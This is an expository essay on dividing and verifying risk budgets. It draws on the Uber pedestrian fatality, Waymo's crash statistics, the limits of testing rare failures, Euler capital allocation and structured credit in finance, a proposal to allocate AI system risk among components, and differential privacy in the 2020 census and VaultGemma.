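Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross its path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When the system finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited another second before braking. Uber had added this delay to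 prevent hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies during it.

The safety driver was looking at a phone and braked only after the impact. Some months earlier, Uber had cut its test-car crews from two people to one. It had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations.

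Suppose a designer had assumed that each of the three layers would fail in 1 emergency in 100. If they failed independently, all three would fail together in 1 emergency in a million. With Volvo's braking off and a safety driver who looks away a third of the time, that rises to about 1 in 300. Testing Volvo's braking by itself would not have revealed this, because the braking worked when it was on. The driver's attention also depended on Uber's system, since people watch a machine less carefully when it usually copes. Uber had weakened its system's response to emergencies, assuming that the driver would make up for it.

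### Why rare failures resist testing

Testing the whole vehicle avoids assumptions about how its parts combine, and it exposes a bad system quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A few thousand miles of testing are enough to establish a crash rate that high.

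Very safe systems are much harder to test. If each independent trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To support a limit of $p$ with 99% confidence, that chance must be at most 1%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{p} \approx \frac{4.6}{p}$$

For one failure in a billion, that means 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli described this difficulty for life-critical software in 1993.

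Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a rational person should believe after a successful test. Someone who starts with no other evidence and watches a program run for $t$ hours without failure should give it only an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours. For example, 100,000 hours without failure justify even odds on the next 100,000. Anyone who expects a billion hours must get nearly all of that confidence from other sources, such as faith in the design or the development process. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support so extreme a number.

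Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same reasoning against developers who rely on miles driven. At 30 miles an hour, their target corresponds to 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning code means starting the driving again. They don't think simulation solves this either. A simulator may have been shown to predict one version's accident rate accurately, but the next version might make an odd manoeuvre once in 100 million hours that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react as people would, the simulator won't reproduce the resulting accidents.

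### Levy and Perl's one-in-a-billion certificate

This arithmetic is a serious problem for Levy and Perl, who divide a budget of one failure in a billion hours among glare, lens damage and sensor noise. They assign no numbers to the three shares, so the ones here are invented. Noise is always present and might get a budget of 0.4 failures in a billion hours. Glare, present 5% of the time, might get 8, and a scratched lens, present 0.1% of the time, might get 200. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these add up to exactly one failure in a billion hours.

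Supporting each limit at 99% confidence then takes about 11.5 billion failure-free trials for noise, 580 million for glare and 23 million for scratches. The total of 12 billion is more than the 4.6 billion for the undivided budget, and all three limits hold together with only 97% confidence. Dividing the budget doesn't reduce testing here because a failure in any one condition is enough to make the system fail, whereas Mobileye's division relies on two subsystems having to fail at once. It does let engineers test rare conditions deliberately instead of waiting for a lens to get scratched. But a scratched lens scatters light and probably makes glare worse, and no share of the budget covers that combination.

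The proposed test takes pictures of pedestrians that the network already classifies correctly and adds random disturbances to each. It records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely for each disturbed picture. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the probability that a disturbance will cause an error. The test then averages the results over all pictures and applies Hoeffding's inequality, as Pai did for the airport signs.

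With a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, Pai's formula gives about 2.6 billion billion pictures, not counting the disturbed versions of each. A computer that processed a million pictures a second would need about 84,000 years. The figure is so large because the inequality has to hold for any failure rate, including rates near one half, where measurements vary most. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and say it is an advantage that they can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't state the size.

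The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. One in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, while in a thousand samples only one or two would normally lie beyond three, so a standard check that the scores fit the curve provides almost no evidence about scores that far out. As evidence of accuracy, Levy and Perl cite a comparison on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where the method came within 1% of exact calculations. If that means one percentage point, the error could be ten million times the budget.

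Two further gaps would remain even with unlimited data. The test starts from pictures that the network gets right, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in perfect conditions. The budget is also per hour, while the test measures errors per picture. Converting between them requires knowing how many pictures the car takes in an hour and how errors persist from one picture to the next, as with the airport signs.

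Levy and Perl call their braking example a proof of concept. They don't report certifying a real system at one in a billion, and they leave full validation to future work. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability before anyone runs the test. This is sound, but their test can't show whether a car meets a target of one in a billion.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use division by conditions more modestly. They argue that a single failure probability with independent trials rarely suits a learned component, and they keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. Engineers can then see where a detector performs badly and where they lack data. They tested this on one component at a time and left combining several components' guarantees to later work.

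### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the fleet's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo publishes the reductions and plots its 95% intervals in charts. The counts below are derived from the published reductions, and the intervals below are calculated from those counts using an exact Poisson method. The calculation ignores uncertainty in the human benchmark, so these intervals are slightly too narrow.

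| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crashes count regardless of fault, unlike in Mobileye's target. For injuries, Waymo also allows for the estimated 32% of human crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

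*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, so the advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. Insurance claims are a partly separate check, because they don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo collaborated on that study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it was not fully independent.

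Waymo's record is strong enough to show fewer injuries, fewer airbag deployments and, across all cities combined, fewer serious injuries. But the count of serious crashes is small, and Waymo leaves out cases for which it can't yet obtain the police report. Two more serious crashes would reduce the improvement from 95% to 91%. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a reduction of 100%, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two serious crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

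The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with the 13 human drivers would have had, but this difference is not statistically significant.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates. At roughly the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over the distance it has driven, so even half that rate would be hard to distinguish from chance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and covers only cities without appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers,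 so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful, sober drivers.

These figures are far from enough to support one in a billion. At 30 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 9 million hours. If a type of accident never happened in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate would be about one in 3 million hours. The figures also pool many versions of the software, so years of good driving by earlier versions could hide a dangerous recent change.

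For this reason, Waymo uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument that divides up the possible hazards and gives criteria for each, with evidence that the car meets them. The crash statistics provide a check on that process after the cars are on the road.

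## Portfolios and structured credit: risk budgets in finance

A bank learns every evening how much each of its trading desks has made or lost, whereas Waymo has driven too few miles to compare death rates. With so much data, a bank or fund can estimate how its positions rise and fall together, then split its total risk into shares that add up to it exactly. Engineers can seldom do this, so they add up component budgets to get a ceiling on the system's failure probability. The bank's split is only as good as its estimates, and similar estimates for pools of mortgages were badly wrong before 2008.

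### Splitting a total exactly

Banks hold capital as a buffer against large losses. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, explains that dividing this capital among the positions that make it necessary helps a bank find dangerous concentrations, charge customers for the risk they bring and choose a better mix of investments.

Suppose a bank has two trading desks whose daily results are uncorrelated and have volatilities (standard deviations) of $3 million and $4 million. The bank's combined volatility is √(3² + 4²), or $5 million. The stand-alone figures add up to $7 million, which is more than the combined volatility. The bank could instead calculate how much closing each desk alone would reduce the total. Closing the first would cut it from $5 million to $4 million, and closing the second would cut it from $5 million to $3 million, but those reductions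 add up to only $3 million.

The Euler rule gives shares that add up to 5. Each position's share is its size $x_i$ times the change in total risk $R$ per small increase in that size:

$$R(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}$$

For a smooth risk measure, this equation holds if and only if scaling every position by the same factor scales the total risk by that factor too, a property called homogeneity of degree 1. Volatility has this property, since doubling both positions gives volatilities of 6 and 8 and doubles the total to 10.

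When risk is measured by volatility, a desk's share is the covariance of its results with the whole portfolio's, divided by the portfolio's volatility. If two desks have volatilities of 3 and 4 and are uncorrelated, the portfolio's volatility is 5 and the shares are 9/5 = 1.8 and 16/5 = 3.2. If their correlation is 0.5, the covariance between them is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6. The portfolio's volatility rises to √(9 + 16 + 2 × 6), about 6.1, and the shares become (9 + 6)/6.1, about 2.5, and (16 + 6)/6.1, about 3.6.

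| Correlation | Total | First desk's share | Second desk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.8 | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The negative share belongs to a hedge, a position that tends to gain when the rest of the portfolio loses. The Euler rule can also produce negative shares under the international capital rules for banks' trading (*Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book*, 2018).

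The rule's main attraction is that it shows which positions to expand. If the desks expect to earn $0.9 million and $1.2 million, each earns 0.3 per unit of its own volatility. When the desks are uncorrelated, however, the first earns 0.5 per unit of its Euler share and the second earns 0.375, and a small expansion of the first desk improves the bank's overall return for its risk. Tasche proves that, for a smooth risk measure, only this rule for assigning shares always identifies the right positions to expand.

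The rule also works at several levels. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) applies it to a bank whose business units each face several types of loss. The bank can divide the total capital among the units and then among the loss types within each unit, or divide it directly among all combinations of unit and loss type. The shares are the same either way.

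Euler shares are awkward to use as limits, though. Both desks hold the same positions in every row of the table, yet the first desk's share ranges from −1 to 3. A desk can exceed its limit because correlations rose or because another desk changed its trades. Tasche cites an objection of this kind, that the rule doesn't suit large firms whose units manage their own risk. Tasche also cites a paper arguing that insurers need no capital allocation at all. Other rules are in use, and *On a capital allocation principle coherent with the Solvency 2 standard formula* (2018) describes four, each with its own assumptions.

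A bank that doesn't trust its correlation estimates can add up the stand-alone figures instead. The two desks' joint volatility can't exceed that sum, 7, however their results move together. This property, called subadditivity, is finance's counterpart to the union bound. The sum can overstate the risk, because uncorrelated desks would use up 7 of the budget while creating only 5 of risk. Some popular risk measures are not subadditive.

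### Value at risk and the two bonds

Volatility treats gains and losses alike, so banks often use measures of loss alone. The 95% value at risk is the smallest amount that losses exceed at most 5% of the time. Expected shortfall at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. In general, at confidence level $\alpha$,

$$ES_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 VaR_u\,du$$

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have:

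- Monotonicity: a portfolio that always does at least as well as another is no riskier.
- Translation invariance: adding a sum of cash lowers the risk by that sum.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every position doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: two portfolios together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

Expected shortfall has all four and is therefore "coherent". Value at risk lacks subadditivity. For example, a bank might hold two $100 bonds from different issuers. Each bond has an independent 4% chance of defaulting within the year, and the bank loses the full $100 on any bond that defaults.

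Each bond alone has a 95% value at risk of zero, because it loses money less than 5% of the time. But the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the pair has a value at risk of $100. If the bonds always defaulted together, the pair's value at risk would be zero, even though the bank would lose $200 in 4% of years.

With twenty such bonds on twenty desks, every desk could report a value at risk of zero, and the bank would still have a 56% chance of at least one default. In his talk *Coherent Measures of Risk*, which has the same title as the paper he co-wrote, Heath concluded that value at risk does not allow a firm to allocate risk limits among its activities. Expected shortfall does better. It is $80 for each bond and about $103 for the independent pair, and it can't exceed $160 for a pair, however the two defaults are related.

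Value at risk does scale with position size, so its Euler shares add up to the total where it is smooth, but in this example it isn't. If the bank holds $90 of one bond and $100 of the other, the value at risk is $90, and the Euler rule assigns all of it to the smaller holding. If that holding rises to $110, the rule assigns everything to the other bond. The shares add up to the total both times, but they are a poor guide to how much risk each bond contributes.

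A position's Euler share of expected shortfall is easier to interpret, because it is the average loss on that position when the whole portfolio does worst. However, with 1,000 days of results and a 97.5% confidence level, the estimate depends on only the worst 25 days. Tasche reports that researchers found estimates of such shares "very volatile" for both value at risk and expected shortfall.

Subadditivity isn't always a realistic assumption. Rau-Bredow (2019) argues in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* that merging two banks can create risk that neither had before. Coherent risk measures rule this out because they are subadditive by definition. Such a measure can be consistent and still misstate the risk if combining two things changes how they behave.

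### Structured credit before 2008

In structured credit, a bank pools bonds, loans or mortgages and sells claims on the pool, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example with two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with 10% probability, nothing. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay, and the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default.

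The senior tranche fails 1% of the time if the defaults are independent, 2.8% if their correlation is 0.2, and 10% if the bonds always default together, in which case it is no safer than a single bond. The tranche is like a system with a backup, for which engineers would add a common-cause term.

Larger pools put a greater share of the money into claims that look safe. With three independent bonds and three tranches, the senior tranche fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so two thirds of the money is in claims safer than the original bonds. Banks could also pool tranches that were hard to sell and divide them into new tranches. The junior tranche of the two-bond pool fails 19% of the time. If a bank combines the junior tranches from two independent pools, the new senior tranche fails only 3.6% of the time. If the two junior tranches always failed together,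 it would fail 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as an original bond.

Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would repay half its value if it did. Default correlation was 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. Each pool's middle tranche covered losses from 6% to 12%, and its senior tranche covered losses above 12%. The researchers pooled the 40 middle tranches, divided that pool in the same way, and rated every tranche on the scale used for company bonds, where AAA means a 0.19% chance of default within ten years and BBB means 3.74%.

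The table shows how two AAA ratings responded to errors in the assumptions, leaving out plus and minus signs.

| Assumption | Senior tranche of one pool | Middle tranche of the repackaged pool |
|---|---|---|
| As first assumed | AAA | AAA |
| Default correlation of 0.4 | A | B |
| Default correlation of 0.6 | BBB | C |
| Default probability of 7.5% | AAA | BBB |
| Default probability of 10% | A | Below the scale |

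An error of 2.5 percentage points in the default probability would barely have changed the bonds' rating, but repackaging magnified its effect. At a default probability of 10%, the repackaged middle tranche lost half its expected payoff, while the ordinary senior tranche lost about 0.01%. The ordinary senior tranche therefore remained a fairly safe investment even when it no longer deserved its rating.

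Real securities had the more fragile structure. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues quote, structured assets made up 2.6% of the collateral in these deals in 1998 and 55% in 2006. Many of these assets were claims on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. There was little historical data on how often such loans defaulted, and the loans in a pool often came from the same regions and years.

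In March 2007, the rating agency Fitch told analysts at an investment firm that its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. When prices did fall, more borrowers defaulted, and at the same time, so the assumed individual default probabilities and correlations were both too low for the same reason. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in deals built from asset-backed securities, including 14% of those initially rated AAA.

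Incentives were also a problem. Issuers paid for the ratings, and banks needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones, so both had reasons to want the top grade. In a message later published by the US securities regulator, one rating analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A probability also doesn't show when failures will occur. Senior tranches fail mostly in deep recessions, so an investor who spread money over many of them could lose on all of them at once.

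Coval and colleagues recommend treating default probabilities and correlations as uncertain instead of using a single best estimate. In the two-bond case, suppose an analyst is 90% sure that defaults are independent and sees a 10% chance that they always happen together. The senior tranche's failure probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, nearly double the 1% under independence. Accounting for this uncertainty would have meant far fewer AAA ratings.

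### Euler allocation for AI systems

The Delegation Risk Framework, a website, proposes using the Euler rule to divide an AI system's risk among its components. The pages that make the proposal have no date or named author, and the project's GitHub page, Quantified Uncertainty's *Delegation Risk*, names only the account that publishes it. *About This Site* describes the work as "exploratory writing", with illustrative numbers and no testing at scale. The source is informal, but it states a natural idea explicitly.

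The Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation* says the method "directly transfers" to AI safety if the risk measure is the probability of system-level harm and engineers can compute each subsystem's marginal impact. It also says that defining a suitable homogeneous measure is a challenge, and that existing schemes such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels go up in steps, while the Euler rule needs smooth changes. Homogeneity and smoothness are what make the shares add up, so the method hasn't transferred yet.

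The page's example splits a harm budget of $10 million a year among the divisions of an AI research organisation. Code generation gets $2 million, which it splits among a coordinator, a generator, a verifier and a human reviewer. The amounts add up, as they would under any other split of $10 million, but the page does not derive any of them from marginal impacts.

*Risk Formalization*, from the same project, defines risk as expected cost, the sum of each harm's probability times its damage. Expected costs add up even when the harms are dependent, so this measure doesn't need the Euler rule. It also treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million, an equivalence few organisations would accept.

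Using the probability of harm instead creates a different problem. Suppose a generator writes dangerous code in 1 task in 100 and a verifier misses 1 in 10 of those cases, so harm occurs in 1 task in 1,000. If the failure rates are treated as position sizes, doubling both makes harm four times as likely, not twice. Each component's Euler share is 1 in 1,000, so the two shares add up to twice the actual risk. With three layers, the shares would add up to three times the risk. Dividing each share by the number of layers makes them add up to the actual risk, but then every layer gets an equal share regardless of how reliable it is.

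The number of tasks might be a better measure of size. If a component handles twice as many similar tasks, its expected harm roughly doubles, as long as nothing else changes. But a human reviewer given twice as much code may check it less carefully. Other ways of enlarging a component's role don't scale. Permission to delete files is either on or off, and doubling the size of a neural network has no predictable effect on the harm it causes. *Compositional Risk Measures*, another of the project's pages, raises similar doubts, citing abrupt changes in behaviour and models that are individually safe but collectively exceed a threshold. The second case resembles Rau-Bredow's objection about bank mergers.

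Developers of AI systems also have less loss history to work with than banks do. A bank can apply years of market prices to the portfolio it holds today. A learned component may have been in use for only weeks before its developer replaces it, and the older version's record may not apply to the new one. If the worst harms have never happened, there is no data from which to estimate how they coincide. Mortgage analysts had the same difficulty with a new type of loan, but they at least knew what a loss was and how to count it. For frontier AI systems, even the fit with established methods is unsettled, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats challenges to established risk management frameworks as a separate category of open problem.

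Some of finance's methods are still useful without the exact split. Engineers can estimate a component's marginal contribution by changing it and measuring the whole system. In the coding example, removing the verifier raises harm from 1 task in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and halving either component's failure rate halves the harm. These estimates are enough to decide which improvement is better value, even if the contributions don't add up to the total risk.

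Tail measures help when failures differ greatly in cost. Suppose two coding agents each cause harm in 1% of tasks. The first agent's failures always cost $100, while the second's cost $100 in 99% of cases and $1 million in the other 1%. The average loss in the worst 1% of tasks is then $100 for the first agent and about $10,100 for the second. Estimating this average takes a lot of data, though. A trial of 1,000 tasks with the second agent would have only about a 10% chance of including a million-dollar loss, so most trials would make the agents look equally safe.

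A stress test can be run without estimating how likely the event is. The investors who questioned Fitch didn't have to forecast a fall in house prices to learn that the ratings couldn't withstand one. A developer can similarly ask what happens if the verifier misses every piece of dangerous code, perhaps because it was trained on the same data as the generator. Harm then occurs in 1 task in 100. If that is unacceptable, the developer can run the code without access to customer data or live systems, which limits the damage even when both components fail.

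## Differential privacy: a budget with proven rules of addition

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses added randomness to limit how much published results can reveal about any one person. A statistical agency that publishes figures from confidential records adds this randomness itself, so it knows exactly how the randomness behaves and doesn't have to estimate it, as a bank must estimate from past prices how its desks' losses move together. The limit on what can be revealed is a budget, and mathematicians have proved how it adds up over many releases, including the thousands of steps that train a neural network.

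### What epsilon and delta limit

Suppose a town wants to publish how many of its residents have diabetes. Someone who knows the diagnosis of everyone except Anna could work out hers by subtraction. To prevent this, the town adds a random number to the count, so that the published figure could easily have occurred whether or not Anna has diabetes.

Let $M$ be the procedure that produces the figure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

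$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Epsilon limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. The probability can change by a factor of at most 1.11 if epsilon is 0.1, 2.7 if it is 1, and 22,000 if it is 10. Delta is an allowance for results that break this limit, and designers try to keep it tiny. For Anna's town, adding a standard kind of noise gives an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, and makes the published count wrong by 10 people on average.

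### How the losses add

If the town publishes a second figure, the two factors multiply, so the epsilons add. After $k$ releases, the total is at most $(k\varepsilon, k\delta)$. This bound is called basic composition, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) notes that some procedures reach it.

Advanced composition gives a smaller epsilon in exchange for a slightly larger delta. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) states it this way, where $\delta'$ is the extra allowance:

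$$\varepsilon' = \sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}\;\varepsilon + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With 1,000 releases at an epsilon of 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total of 10. If $\delta'$ is one in a million, advanced composition gives about 1.8. With 4,000 releases, the totals are 40 and 3.7. The advanced total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases because some noisy answers point towards Anna having diabetes and others point away, so the evidence partly cancels, like the results of uncorrelated trading desks. With only a few releases, advanced composition gives a higher total than basic composition. In this example, it gives a lower total from the 29th release. Kairouz and his co-authors later found the exact bound.

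The questions can be related. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (2023) proves that the basic bound is the same whether each procedure works alone or uses the earlier results, so it still holds if an attacker studies 499 answers before choosing the 500th question. Only the fresh noise, which the designer controls, has to be independent.

### Dividing the 2020 census budget

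The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to the 2020 population figures that states use to draw voting districts. On 8 June 2021, a committee of its senior career executives set the total epsilon at 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing units, according to the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021). *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that the same committee controlled how the total was split.

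The Bureau's engineers kept their accounts in a different unit, $\rho$ (rho), which suits noise that follows a bell curve. A set of counts with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ costs

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far one person's record can move the counts. Rhos add exactly, and an analyst can convert the total into an epsilon for any chosen delta, here one in 10 billion. The Bureau's technical paper, *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), gives a total rho of 2.63, made up of 2.56 for people and 0.07 for housing units. The engineers split each part among geographic levels, whose costs add because the same person is counted in a block, a county and a state.

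| Level | People, April 2021 trial | People, final | Housing units, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| State | 14.9% | 35.1% | 0.5% |
| County | 7.6% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Tract | 5.0% | 16.8% | 35.5% |
| Block group | 16.8% | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Block | 50.7% | 4.0% | 12.1% |

The Bureau then divided each level's share among sets of counts. At county level, 76% of the share for people went to total population and 18% to the most detailed breakdown, which has 2,016 combinations of residence type, age group, Hispanic origin and race. The county totals therefore had a rho of 2.56 × 10.9% × 76%, or about 0.21. Moving one person to another county changes two counts by one each, so $\Delta^2$ is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.2 people. Noise of that size should make the average error about 1.7 people. When the Bureau ran the final system on 2010 census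 data, county totals were wrong by 1.75 people on average, which is closer to the prediction from a component's share than most risk budgets allow.

### Who needed how much accuracy

The Bureau derived its total budget from the accuracy users needed, whereas aviation regulators started from the accident rate they would accept. The Bureau's first target was for the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population to be within 5 percentage points of the true share in at least 95% of areas. Engineers searched for the smallest budget that met this target and arrived at a rho of 1.095. They used the 2010 data because tuning the system on the 2020 answers would have leaked information about those answers.

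Data users then complained about errors on tribal lands, in small towns and in racially diverse areas, and the committee more than doubled the budget. It allocated nearly a third of the final budget for data about people to separating the population of tribal areas from that of the rest of each state. Blocks received much less than in the trial, even in absolute terms, which made it harder to locate a particular person.

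Counts for single blocks were still wrong by almost 5 people on average in the 2010 test. They tended to be too high for small blocks and too low for large ones. The technical paper attributes this bias to the rule that no published count may be negative. If noise turns a true zero into −3, the system has to raise it to at least zero and take the extra people from other counts.

Senator Jim Banks later claimed that the privacy method had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* quotes the population researcher Steven Ruggles, who replied that the method could not have affected the distribution of seats. Ruggles is right, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine that distribution.

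In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned added noise in all new Census Bureau statistics. The preferred method is now coarsening (rounding figures or using broader categories), and the Bureau may withhold figures as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Bureau, objects in Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that coarsening will "reduce the level of detail drastically".

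Coarsening also has no comparable rule of addition. Suppose one table shows that a village has 12 residents aged 60 or over, and another shows that 11 are aged 65 or over. Each looks harmless, but together they reveal that one resident is aged 60 to 64. A third table, on incomes by age, might then reveal what that person earns.

### Training a neural network within the budget

Developers can apply the same accounting to a learned component. In ordinary training, a program repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates how each would change the network's weights (its gradient), and adjusts the weights. In private training, the program first shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, to limit each example's influence, and adds noise drawn from a bell curve to the sum of the gradients. Each adjustment counts as one release, and composition gives the total privacy loss for the run.

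*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained using this method. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. The guarantee is an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 in 10 billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Leaving delta aside, someone who thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a given sequence was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most about 7 in 1,000 by studying the model.

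Most of the reduction in the total rho comes from choosing the batches at random. The dataset held 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch, and an attacker can't tell which batches included it. If every step had used every sequence with the same relative noise, the total rho would have been about 130,000.

Google's researchers also tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorization in this model, but they did detect some in every earlier Gemma model they tested. Those earlier models were all trained without differential privacy.

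Training with differential privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's performance. The table compares VaultGemma with Google's Gemma 3 and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and gives the average share of correct statements in text about science.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
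|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct statements about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. Google estimates that private training currently produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

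### Where the guarantee stops

VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence rather than a person. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For text that appears seven times, epsilon rises from 2 to 14 and delta to about 1 in 50,000. A phone number that appears on a hundred web pages has practically no guaranteed protection.

Correlated records cause a similar problem. Members of a household often share an ethnic background, so an attacker can combine their census records to infer it. For a family of five, rho could be up to 25 times as high as for one person, because it grows with the square of the change in the counts. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent people from learning about Anna from other people's data. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can charge her more for smoking whether or not she took part.

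*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) describes "privacy hazards" that arise when the mathematics is put into practice. For example, computers round random numbers, and the rounding can reveal which dataset produced a result. The Census Bureau avoided this with exact arithmetic, but it departed from the theory elsewhere. It published state populations and the number of housing units in each block without noise, and its privacy accounting leaves out whatever these figures reveal. Staff also compared the protected data with the confidential originals before release, which could have leaked information if they had rejected a version.

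Researchers also disagree about what a large total means. An epsilon of 19.61 allows a factor of about 330 million. On that figure alone, an attacker choosing between two equally likely versions of a person's record might be right almost every time, but the figure exaggerates the danger, partly because the Bureau converted the rhos for people and housing into epsilons before adding them. Adding the rhos first gives an epsilon of at most 18.2.

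Calculating directly from the noise is more informative. An attacker who knows everyone else's answers must still tell apart two bell curves whose centres are √(2 × 2.63), or about 2.3, standard deviations apart. The best possible guess is then right about 87% of the time, compared with 50% without the census figures. This does limit the attacker, though perhaps less than people expected when they filled in the form. Researchers are still working on how to express this limit, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) includes in its subtitle the question of what 19.61 means for the census.

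### Why accident probabilities don't add in this way

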